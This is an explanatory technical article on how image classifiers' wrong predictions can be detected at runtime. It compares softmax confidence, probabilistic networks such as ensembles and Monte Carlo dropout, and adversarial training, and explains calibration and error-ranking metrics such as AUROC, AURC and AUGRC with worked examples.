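# Detecting a neural network's misclassifications at runtime with probabilistic networks and adversarial training

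## What does it mean for a neural network to detect its own misclassifications, and how is success measured?

Misclassification detection is the task of telling a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones without knowing the true labels. These classifiers are neural networks that take an input, usually an image, and return a probability for each class. The last layer, called the softmax, computes these probabilities from one raw number per class (a logit), and the network predicts the most probable class. The prediction is sometimes wrong, and the user can't tell, because the label "benign" on a scan looks the same whether or not it is correct. Researchers call these errors silent failures.

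Even a well-engineered neural network misclassifies some inputs. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that a learned model keeps some residual error rate even on test data drawn from the same source as its training data. In ordinary software, a monitoring function can catch a crash or a faulty sensor by checking fixed rules. A learned model has no written specification to check against, so its monitor has to predict errors. The network's own uncertainty is a natural warning sign, and two lines of research try to make it more useful. Probabilistic neural networks have outputs designed to express how unsure the model is. Adversarial training trains a network on inputs altered to raise its loss (the quantity that training reduces). Whether either method makes errors easier to catch has to be tested, and the answer can reverse depending on the measure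 used.

### A score and a threshold

A runtime monitor accepts or rejects each prediction of a network while the network is in use. Nearly all monitors have a confidence score $g(x)$, which is higher when the prediction is more likely to be right, and a threshold $\tau$. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) defines the combined system as one that outputs the predicted class $m(x)$ if $g(x)\ge\tau$ and rejects the input otherwise. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) instead uses an uncertainty value and rejects an input when that value reaches the threshold, which has the same effect.

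Rejecting an input is only useful if something else takes over. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a car that warns the driver and hands back control. In a hospital, the fallback would be a doctor who reads the scan. A classifier that may decline to answer performs selective classification, and its coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Raising $\tau$ lowers coverage and, if the score is any good, lowers the error rate among the remaining answers. Choosing $\tau$ for a deployed system is a separate problem. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, note that most research on monitors skips it and compares scores across all thresholds at once.

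The simplest score is the probability the network already computes for its predicted class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this largest softmax probability as a baseline for later methods. They trained ordinary image classifiers on three standard datasets and measured how often a random correct prediction on the test images scored higher than a random incorrect one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate was 97% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 87% on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes).

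The same experiment shows that the score is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a prediction is correct. Averaged over only the wrong predictions, the largest probability was still 86% on MNIST, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100. When given random noise, the digit classifier assigned some digit a probability of 91%. The score is far too high for wrong predictions, but it is even higher for correct ones, and a monitor needs only that difference.

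The baseline, the largest softmax probability, has held up surprisingly well. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared it with scores from four research fields that had rarely been compared with one another, on datasets ranging from CIFAR to wildlife camera images and microscope slides of tissue. None of the published methods they tested beat it across a realistic range of error sources. Softmax scores, either from a single pass or averaged over fifty passes with randomly disabled units (Monte Carlo dropout), were best or close to best everywhere except on images from entirely new classes. The study covered methods available in 2022, on modest networks, so it does not rule out later improvements. But a new method still has to improve on the baseline, and many methods that looked good in their own papers failed to do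 so.

### Why the prediction was wrong

Lust and Condurache sort misclassified inputs into three types. Inputs of the first type resemble the training data but lie close to the boundary between two classes, and are misclassified because the boundary is slightly off or noise has pushed them across it. Inputs of the second type are unlike the training data because the camera, the weather or the object itself is new. The third type is adversarial examples, which someone has altered to cause an error. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues use nearly the same categories, which they call generalization error, distributional error and adversarial error.

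These types partly overlap. An adversarial example can lie near a boundary or far outside the training data, and a boundary case may reflect either real ambiguity in the picture (data uncertainty) or something the model never learned (knowledge uncertainty). Lust and Condurache concede that one often cannot tell afterwards which of these caused a given error.

Misclassification detection usually concerns errors on hard but familiar inputs, which are the main subject here. It is easily confused with out-of-distribution detection, which tests whether an input differs from the training data, regardless of whether the network classifies it correctly. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier for apes and bears. An ape whose breed was missing from the training data is in some sense an outlier, but the classifier may well label it correctly, in which case a monitor that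 rejects it has made a mistake. A mislabelled ape of a familiar breed counts as an inlier, so a detector scores better on the standard out-of-distribution test if it accepts the error. Dang and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the monitor's target as any wrong prediction, whatever its cause. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) counts an accepted prediction as a failure if it is wrong *or* if the input came from outside the training distribution.

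### Adversarial examples

Adversarial training uses adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to raise the network's loss. A perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, caps the size of the change. Under the most common rule, the max norm, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. In Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a budget of 0.007 was enough to change a large image classifier's prediction, and 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

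Their explanation for why so little suffices starts from a plain linear model, one that multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight and adds up the results. Shift every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. If the weights have average size $m$, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. Each pixel barely changes, but the effect grows with the number of pixels, and images have a lot of pixels. Random noise of the same size does far less damage, because its contributions tend to cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them, and this gave them the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

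$$
x' = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).
$$

Here $L$ is the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$ with true label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss, and the method moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. This takes one backward pass through the network.

One step is a crude way to find the worst point within the budget, since the loss surface bends. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used an iterated form, projected gradient descent (PGD):

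$$
x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).
$$

Each step has a smaller size $\alpha$ and uses a fresh gradient, and $\Pi$ projects any result outside the budget back into it. To check whether this search misses points with much higher loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random positions around each of several test images. The runs ended at different places but with very similar losses. The researchers took this as evidence that PGD finds roughly the highest loss that any gradient-based attack can find. This is a conjecture supported by experiments, and they acknowledge that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

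Adversarial errors are hard for a monitor to catch because the network often makes them with high confidence. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with FGSM at a budget of 0.25 (pixel values run from 0 to 1, and people can still read the digits), it misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1, the error rate was 87.15% and the average probability on the wrong label was 96.6%. A threshold on the largest softmax probability would have to be very high to reject such predictions.

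### Calibration is one thing, error ranking another

A confidence score can be used to estimate the probability that a prediction is correct (calibration) or to rank wrong predictions below correct ones (ranking). *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) recommends treating these as separate tasks. Much of the confusion in this literature comes from papers that improve one and claim to have improved the other.

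Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. Take 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each: if the network is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute by sorting $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins:

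$$
\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_b)-\text{conf}(B_b)\big|.
$$

Zero is the best score. Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were badly overconfident by this measure, although more accurate than the small, well-calibrated networks of earlier decades.

Two older measures score the whole predictive distribution, meaning all the probabilities a network assigns for one input. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the true class, so a confident error raises it sharply. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Lower is better for both. Both are also proper scoring rules, meaning that their expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

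One measure of error ranking is AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the share of right predictions that pass the monitor (the true-positive rate, when right predictions count as positive) against the share of wrong ones that pass (the false-positive rate) as the threshold moves from high to low. AUROC is the chance that a random right prediction gets a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counted as one half. A score that carries no information therefore gets 0.5, as *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) explains for its own evaluation. The percentages from Hendrycks and Gimpel above are AUROC values.

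AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate uses only the threshold at which 95% of correct predictions pass, and measures the share of wrong predictions that also pass. A lower rate is better. Papers differ in which class they treat as positive. Dang and colleagues count unsafe predictions as positive, which makes the same quantity the false-negative rate at 95% true-negative rate.

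When errors are rare, a high AUROC can also make a monitor look better than it is. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel's network misclassified 4.96% of the 10,000 test images, about 500. A threshold that rejected one in ten correct predictions would produce about 950 false alarms, nearly twice the number of errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision–recall curve with errors as the positive class, where precision is the share of rejected predictions that are wrong. On CIFAR-10 this area was 43%, compared with 5% for a random score, while the AUROC was 93%. *$TCP_\alpha$* (2026), a study of confidence in music classification with few errors to detect, relies mainly on this area and the false-positive rate at 95% for the same reason.

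A toy example shows that a network can do well on calibration and badly on ranking, or the reverse. Two networks classify the same ten inputs into two classes, and each gets eight right. Network A assigns every prediction a probability of 0.8. Network B assigns 0.99 to its eight correct predictions and 0.95 to its two wrong ones.

| Measure | Network A | Network B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | equal |
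| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.18 | A |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.50 | 0.61 | A |
| Brier score | 0.32 | 0.36 | A |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| False-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate | 100% | 0% | B |
| AURC | 0.20 | 0.03 | B |
| AUGRC | 0.10 | 0.02 | B |

Network A is perfectly calibrated: it claims 80% and delivers 80%. As a monitor it is useless, because every prediction has the same score and no threshold can separate the errors. Network B is overconfident throughout (average confidence 0.98, accuracy 0.80), yet a threshold at 0.97 catches both errors and rejects nothing else. All three measures that look at the probabilities themselves prefer A. (The last two rows come up below.)

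This case is extreme because A's score never varies. If a calibrated score does vary, higher scores go with a higher chance of being right, so its AUROC must exceed 0.5, though calibration does not guarantee by how much. Repairing calibration also does little to improve ranking. The standard method is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number chosen on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this does not change accuracy. With two classes, it also keeps the confidence scores in the same order, so AUROC does not change. With more classes, the order can change somewhat.

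Ties like those of network A occur in practice because of rounding. On very accurate networks, the softmax often outputs numbers so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, which erases their order. Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect on a vision transformer (a large, modern type of image network) classifying CIFAR-10. For the same network with the same errors, the AUROC of the largest softmax probability was 85.9% with the default 32-bit arithmetic and 94.9% with 64-bit arithmetic. Some published improvements over the softmax baseline may be partly due to this rounding, so anyone comparing scores on such networks should check the precision first.

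NLL and the Brier score each reflect both calibration and ranking. This matters particularly for probabilistic networks, because work on them has traditionally reported these two measures. Geifman and colleagues note that the original work on deep ensembles (several networks trained separately, with their predictions averaged) judged its confidence estimates this way. A better NLL means that the probabilities improved in some respect, but as the table shows, errors may be no easier to pick out. NLL can even get worse while accuracy improves. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, its test error fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which its test NLL was getting worse. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a recent study of image classifiers on unfamiliar data, reports both families of measures separately, which seems sensible.

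### Measures that also depend on accuracy

AUROC measures only how well the score ranks the classifier's errors. People who deploy a system care about how many errors go undetected, which depends just as much on how many errors the classifier makes. Two summary metrics combine ranking quality and the number of errors.

A risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate among accepted predictions (the selective risk) changes as the confidence threshold is lowered and a larger share of predictions is accepted (the coverage). Geifman and colleagues drew this curve for a CIFAR-100 classifier, using the softmax score as the confidence. The error rate was 0.29 at full coverage and 0.06 with the less confident half rejected. The area under the curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), which applies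 AURC to classifiers for a type of brain tumour, describes it as the risk that remains when one keeps only the most certain cases.

Even a perfect ranking does not bring AURC to zero if the classifier makes errors. In the CIFAR-100 example, a score that ranked every error below every correct prediction would allow error-free answers up to a coverage of 0.71, but any higher coverage would include errors. The lowest possible AURC for this classifier is therefore about 0.048, and only a more accurate classifier could go lower. Geifman and colleagues proposed subtracting this optimum to isolate the quality of the ranking. According to Traub and colleagues, later work found that the difference still varies with accuracy.

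AURC also gives the most weight to errors at the top of the confidence ranking. An error in first place counts in the selective risk at every level of coverage, and at low coverage there are few other predictions to dilute it. In a test set of 10,000, it adds about fourteen times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found a method that had higher accuracy and better ranking than its rival but a worse AURC, because of a few highly confident errors out of 446. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabelled.

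Their remedy, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the number of *all* inputs and not just the accepted ones. Averaged over coverage, this is the rate of silent failures among everything the system processes. In the same test set of 10,000, the error in first place now adds only twice as much as the one in the middle. AUGRC also has a simple relation to the other quantities:

$$
\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc})+\tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2 .
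$$

AUGRC is half the probability that two randomly drawn inputs are either both misclassified, or one misclassified and one classified correctly, with the misclassified one given the higher confidence. When Traub and colleagues re-evaluated 13 confidence scores on six datasets using AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three scores changed on five of the datasets. Three of these researchers had also worked on the 2022 benchmark that recommended AURC as the field's main measure, so they were partly correcting their own advice.

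The formula shows that AUGRC can improve even when a network gets worse at ranking its own errors, because it also depends on accuracy. A network with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.014. If retraining raises accuracy to 95% but lowers AUROC to 0.80, AUGRC improves to 0.011. If retraining instead lowers accuracy to 85% and raises AUROC to 0.93, AUGRC worsens to 0.020. AUGRC measures silent failures, and in both cases the more accurate network has fewer of them. A paper that reports only AURC or AUGRC therefore can't show whether a gain came from better uncertainty estimates or from higher accuracy.

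Jaeger and colleagues found a case in which AUROC and AURC favored different methods. Their benchmark confirmed the ConfidNet paper's result that ConfidNet, which trains an extra module to predict the probability of the true class, has a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better AURC on both datasets, clearly on CIFAR-100 (0.067 against 0.073) and barely on CIFAR-10. In the same benchmark, vision transformers beat older convolutional networks on AURC nearly everywhere because they were more accurate, although they ranked errors only about as well as the older networks did.

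AUROC alone can mislead when the method being tested changes the network. A method that alters training also alters which inputs the network gets wrong, so each method is scored on a different set of errors. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method could make the classifier worse by adding obvious errors that any score would catch, and get a higher AUROC as a result. Adversarial training changes the network far more than computing a new score from a finished network does, so both problems can arise. To support the claim that adversarial training makes errors easier to detect, an experiment has to report both AUROC and accuracy, and compare them with those of a normally trained network that uses its largest softmax probability as the score.

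## How does a probabilistic neural network express uncertainty?

A probabilistic neural network outputs a probability for every possible output instead of a single answer. These probabilities form its predictive distribution, $p_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ a possible output and $\theta$ the network's parameters. A softmax classifier already produces such a distribution, for instance 0.7 for "benign" and 0.3 for "malignant". A regression network, which predicts a quantity such as a distance or a temperature, normally outputs one number, so a monitor has no measure of uncertainty to compare with a threshold.

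Adding probabilities to an output is easy. Whether they carry any information depends on the loss that training reduces.

### Proper scoring rules

Take an ambiguous input whose true class probabilities are $q_k$, and let the network assign $p_k$. In this notation, the expected value of a proper scoring rule, with the label drawn from $q$, is lowest when $p=q$. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, make training on such a rule the first step of their recipe. (They flip the sign, so that higher is better.)

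The negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule because of Gibbs' inequality. The proof needs only the fact that $\log t\le t-1$, with equality at $t=1$ alone. If every $q_k$ is above zero,

$$
\sum_k q_k\log p_k-\sum_k q_k\log q_k=\sum_k q_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}\le\sum_k q_k\Big(\frac{p_k}{q_k}-1\Big)=\sum_k p_k-\sum_k q_k=0 .
$$

Therefore, no choice of $p$ has a higher expected log-likelihood than $q$, and $p$ equals that maximum only if $p_k=q_k$ for every class. For example, if the first of two classes has a true probability of 0.7, a network that assigns it 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.611. The expected loss rises to 0.693 for an underconfident prediction of 0.5 and to 0.765 for an overconfident prediction of 0.9.

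The Brier score is also proper. Write $\delta_{ky}$ for a number that is 1 when $k$ is the true class and 0 otherwise. Then

$$
\mathbb E\sum_k(\delta_{ky}-p_k)^2=\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2+\sum_k q_k(1-q_k).
$$

The second sum does not depend on the network, and the first is zero only at $p=q$. In the same example, the expected Brier score is 0.42 for a predicted probability of 0.7 and 0.50 for a prediction of either 0.5 or 0.9. The Brier score penalizes underconfidence and overconfidence equally here, whereas the log-likelihood penalizes overconfidence more.

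One reasonable-looking loss that fails the test is $1-p_y$, the total probability the network assigns to the wrong classes. In the example, the expected loss is $0.7(1-p)+0.3p=0.7-0.4p$, which is lowest at $p=1$. Training on this loss would push the network towards complete certainty on a 70:30 case.

Ordinary classifiers are overconfident even though their standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative log-likelihood, which is a proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule guarantees that predicting the true probabilities minimizes the expected loss, but a training set usually contains each image once, with one label. A large network can lower its loss on that image by moving the probability of that label towards 1, even if half of all experts would have chosen another label.

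### Teaching a network to predict its own variance

For regression, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give the network two outputs, a mean $\mu_\theta(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2_\theta(x)$. They treat the observed value as a draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with that mean and variance, and train on its negative log-likelihood:

$$
-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\log\sigma^2_\theta(x)}{2}+\frac{(y-\mu_\theta(x))^2}{2\sigma^2_\theta(x)}+\text{constant}.
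$$

A larger variance shrinks the second term but raises the first. If the prediction misses by 3, the loss (leaving out the constant) is 4.50 with a variance of 1, 1.60 with a variance of 9, and 2.35 with a variance of 100. The variance that minimizes the loss is the squared error for a single observation, and the average squared error over many similar inputs. Gast and Roth (2018) explain in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* that the network can therefore lower its loss by improving the mean, or by raising the variance where the mean is likely to be wrong.

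Squared error, the usual regression loss, cannot by itself train a network to predict variance. The loss doesn't contain the variance, so its gradient for the variance output is zero, and that output's own weights would stay at their random starting values. The mean output doesn't indicate the variance either, because its best value is the average of $y$ for that input, which is the same whether the outcomes scatter by 1 or by 100.

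A variance also has to be positive, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues pass the second output through the function $\log(1+e^z)$ and add a small constant such as $10^{-6}$. Gast and Roth instead let the network predict the logarithm of the variance. Both methods enlarge only the last layer.

### What several networks add

The predicted variance reflects the scatter of the training data, which is called data uncertainty. Suppose all training inputs lie between 0 and 30 and the monitor receives an input of 60. The network still outputs a mean and a variance, but no training example constrained them there. Another network that fits the same data equally well could give a quite different answer at 60, and the first network's output does not show this.

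Training several networks from different random starts makes such differences visible. Near the training data they have to agree, because the loss penalizes any network that departs from the data. Elsewhere they are free to differ, and their disagreement is a sign of knowledge uncertainty. To combine $M$ networks, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues average their predictive distributions with equal weight:

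$$
p(y\mid x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_{\theta_m}(y\mid x).
$$

For a classifier this means averaging the class probabilities. For regression it gives a mixture of Gaussians, which they replace with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance:

$$
\mu_*=\frac1M\sum_m\mu_m,\qquad
\sigma_*^2=\frac1M\sum_m\big(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2\big)-\mu_*^2 .
$$

Three networks with means 2, 3 and 4, each with variance 1, give $\mu_*=3$ and $\sigma_*^2=(5+10+17)/3-9\approx1.67$. Rearranging the formula shows where the extra 0.67 comes from:

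$$
\sigma_*^2=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2}_{1.00}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2}_{0.67}.
$$

The first part is the average noise that the networks predict, and the second is the spread of their means. An older, simpler method trains several networks on squared error and uses only the spread. With plenty of data, the networks converge on the same mean and the spread falls towards zero, even if the outcomes are noisy. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this method worked less well than learning the variance on a one-dimensional toy problem.

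Averaging the networks' predicted distributions also guarantees a loss (negative log-likelihood) no higher than the networks' average loss, because the logarithm is concave. For example, if three networks give the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their losses are 0.105, 0.511 and 1.204, which average 0.607. The averaged probability is 0.6, which has a loss of 0.511. Averaging does not guarantee a better ranking of errors.

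### Splitting the uncertainty of a classifier

A classifier has no variance output, so the split uses entropy. The entropy of a distribution is $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely.

Let $p_m$ be the distribution from network $m$ and $\bar p$ the average. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average, $H(\bar p)$. Data uncertainty is the average of the separate entropies, because a network that assigns 50:50 reports ambiguity all by itself. Knowledge uncertainty is what remains:

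$$
\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}-\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{data}}
=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sum_k p_{m,k}\log\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}}_{\text{knowledge}} .
$$

The right-hand side comes from writing $H(\bar p)$ as $-\frac1M\sum_m\sum_k p_{m,k}\log\bar p_k$, since $\bar p_k$ is the average of the $p_{m,k}$, and collecting the logarithms. By Gibbs' inequality again, each network's inner sum is at least zero, and it is zero only if that network's distribution equals the average, so knowledge uncertainty measures only disagreement among the networks.

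This difference is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network, or how much one would learn about the label on average by finding out which network is right. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, use the same formula with the same names for its parts, but compute it from a single Dirichlet network, which outputs a distribution over class probabilities.

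Here are two sets of three networks, with the probability that each assigns to the first of two classes:

| | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged probability | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total uncertainty (nats) | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Data uncertainty (nats) | 0.536 | 0.673 |
| Knowledge uncertainty (nats) | 0.137 | 0 |

In the first set, the separate entropies are 0.325, 0.673 and 0.611, which average to 0.536. The second set has no disagreement, so all of its uncertainty counts as data uncertainty. A monitor that uses either the largest averaged probability or total entropy gives both inputs the same score. A monitor that uses only knowledge uncertainty would rate the second input as perfectly safe, although the networks' probabilities imply a 40% chance of error.

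The split depends on which networks are in the set. If they all make the same mistake, their predictions match and the formula gives zero knowledge uncertainty.

### Other ways to get a distribution, and what they cost

An ensemble of five networks needs five times as much computation as a single network, both for training and for each input. Researchers have long looked for alternatives that are more principled, less computationally intensive, or both.

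Bayesian neural networks are the principled option. The designer states a prior distribution over the parameters before training, and the data turn it into a posterior distribution, which gives more weight to parameters that explain the data well. The prediction then averages over all parameter values:

$$
p(y\mid x)=\int \pi(\theta)\,p_\theta(y\mid x)\,d\theta ,
$$

where $\pi(\theta)$ is the posterior density of the parameter values $\theta$. The ensemble formula looks like a crude version of this integral with a handful of samples, though nothing ensures that the networks are draws from the posterior. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size. A common approximation, variational inference, gives each parameter its own mean and standard deviation and fits both to the data. As *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) notes, this doubles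 the number of parameters to train. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add that the result depends on how good the approximation is and on whether the prior is sensible, and designers often pick priors for convenience. A cheaper variant, the last-layer Laplace approximation, places a Gaussian around the last layer's weights once training is over. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists the absence of retraining among its advantages.

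Monte Carlo dropout takes little extra work to implement because many networks already train with dropout, which disables a random selection of units at each step to prevent overfitting. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani, who proposed the method, leave dropout on during use, run the same input through the network many times and average the results. The method adds no parameters, and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out that switching dropout back on is enough to apply it to a trained network.

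Gal and Ghahramani derived Monte Carlo dropout as a form of variational inference. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt this interpretation. They argue that a posterior has to depend on the data, but practitioners often set the dropout rate without consulting the data. To them, it seems more natural to view the passes as an ensemble of networks that share weights. The drawback of sharing weights is that the passes resemble one another more than separately trained networks do. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared Monte Carlo dropout with a deep ensemble, using an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The deep ensemble was more accurate (95.2% versus 93.6%) and better calibrated.

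Gast and Roth wanted to avoid repeated passes altogether. They start from the assumption that the input contains a little Gaussian noise and compute how it spreads through the network. Every unit carries a mean and a variance instead of one value. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights $W$ and adds $b$, the rules are simple:

$$
\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad v'=(W\circ W)\,v ,
$$

where $W\circ W$ squares each weight. With weights 2 and −1 on two inputs of variance 0.1, the output variance is $0.4+0.1=0.5$. Most networks follow such a layer with a rectifier, which replaces negative values by zero. A Gaussian that passes through a rectifier is no longer Gaussian, but its mean and variance have exact formulas:

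$$
\mu'=\mu\,\Phi\!\big(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\big)+\sigma\,\phi\!\big(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\big),\qquad
v'=(\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi\!\big(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\big)+\mu\sigma\,\phi\!\big(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\big)-\mu'^2 .
$$

Here $\sigma$ is the square root of the incoming variance, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard Gaussian. An input with mean 0 and variance 1 gives a rectifier output with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. The method then treats the outputs as Gaussian and independent, though neither assumption is strictly true, and moves on to the next layer.

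For a network that estimates how pixels move between video frames, the fully probabilistic version ran at 38 frames per second, compared with 106 for the plain network and 3 for a dropout version with 30 samples. Changing only the output layer, so that it predicts a distribution, barely slowed the network (101 frames per second).

The method is fast, but its weights stay fixed, so the variance it computes covers noise in the data and leaves out knowledge uncertainty, which Gast and Roth chose to disregard. Their classification results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, the propagating network with a Dirichlet output layer was more accurate than the plain one (91.5% against 90.6%), but its negative log-likelihood was worse (0.450 against 0.369). Monte Carlo dropout had the best value, 0.327. To support their claim that the new uncertainties follow the errors more closely, Gast and Roth plot entropy against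 loss, which is weaker evidence than an AUROC would have been.

### Do these methods catch more errors than the softmax score?

In the most direct recent test, *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 datasets. They used three versions of a vision transformer to detect diabetic retinopathy, age-related macular degeneration and glaucoma, giving nine combinations of disease and model. The uncertainty scores included the largest softmax probability, Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes, an ensemble of five, and test-time augmentation, which runs the network on 20 randomly altered copies of an image and measures how much the outputs vary.

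The ensemble's disagreement, measured by the standard deviation of its probabilities, had a worse (higher) AURC than the largest softmax probability in all nine combinations. For one model on glaucoma, the AURC was 0.106 for the ensemble, 0.078 for the softmax score and 0.042 for test-time augmentation. For the same model on diabetic retinopathy, the softmax score was best at 0.167, followed by augmentation at 0.184 and the ensemble at 0.190.

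This result is evidence against using disagreement as the confidence score, but much weaker evidence against ensembles. The standard deviation is zero whenever the networks agree, even if they all give a probability of 0.6, so it ranks ambiguous images among the safest. Jebeli and colleagues also froze the pretrained part of the network and trained only five separate final layers on top of it, which leaves far less room for disagreement than training five networks from scratch. Part of test-time augmentation's gain in AURC may come from accuracy, because averaging over altered copies of an image changes the predictions themselves.

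Complete ensembles do modestly better. In *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library, an ensemble of three vision transformers reached 82.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, compared with 80.7% for a single model. With temperature scaling, the ensemble reached an AURC of 4.41%, which the paper describes as a slight gain. On CIFAR-10, *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) compared an ensemble of five separately trained networks with MoDEX, a single network that combines several internal opinions in one pass. For misclassification detection, the area under the precision–recall curve was 99.32% for the ensemble and 99.18% for MoDEX. Values this high suggest that correct predictions count as the positive class, in which case a random score would get about 92.5%, but the difference between the two methods is small even against that baseline.

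### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be told apart?

A monitor that only has to detect misclassifications does not need to separate knowledge uncertainty from data uncertainty. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) divides the expected loss at an input into the loss $A$ that even the best possible predictor would incur and the excess $E$ that the network's imperfection adds. The rule that minimizes errors among accepted predictions at a given coverage rejects the inputs with the largest $A+E$, because an accepted error does the same damage whatever its cause. If the user also limits the average excess loss, the best score becomes $(1-\lambda)A+\lambda E$, with $\lambda$ between ½ and 1. At $\lambda=1$, only knowledge uncertainty counts. Misclassification detection corresponds to $\lambda=\frac{1}{2}$, where only the total matters. For plain error counting,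 that total is one minus the true probability of the predicted class, and the largest averaged probability directly estimates this true probability.

The split would still help decide what to do with a rejected input, since more training data can reduce $E$ but not $A$. In practice, the two estimates tend to be correlated. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet and found none that separated the two. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that the two entropy terms of a deep ensemble on ImageNet were nearly perfectly correlated.

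Paplhám and colleagues object that a high correlation between $A$ and $E$ can be correct. They used CIFAR-10H, which has 10,000 images with about fifty human labels each. The spread of an image's labels approximates its true class probabilities. On these images, the true $A$ and $E$ had a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean identical order. A network often makes most of its errors on images that people also find ambiguous.

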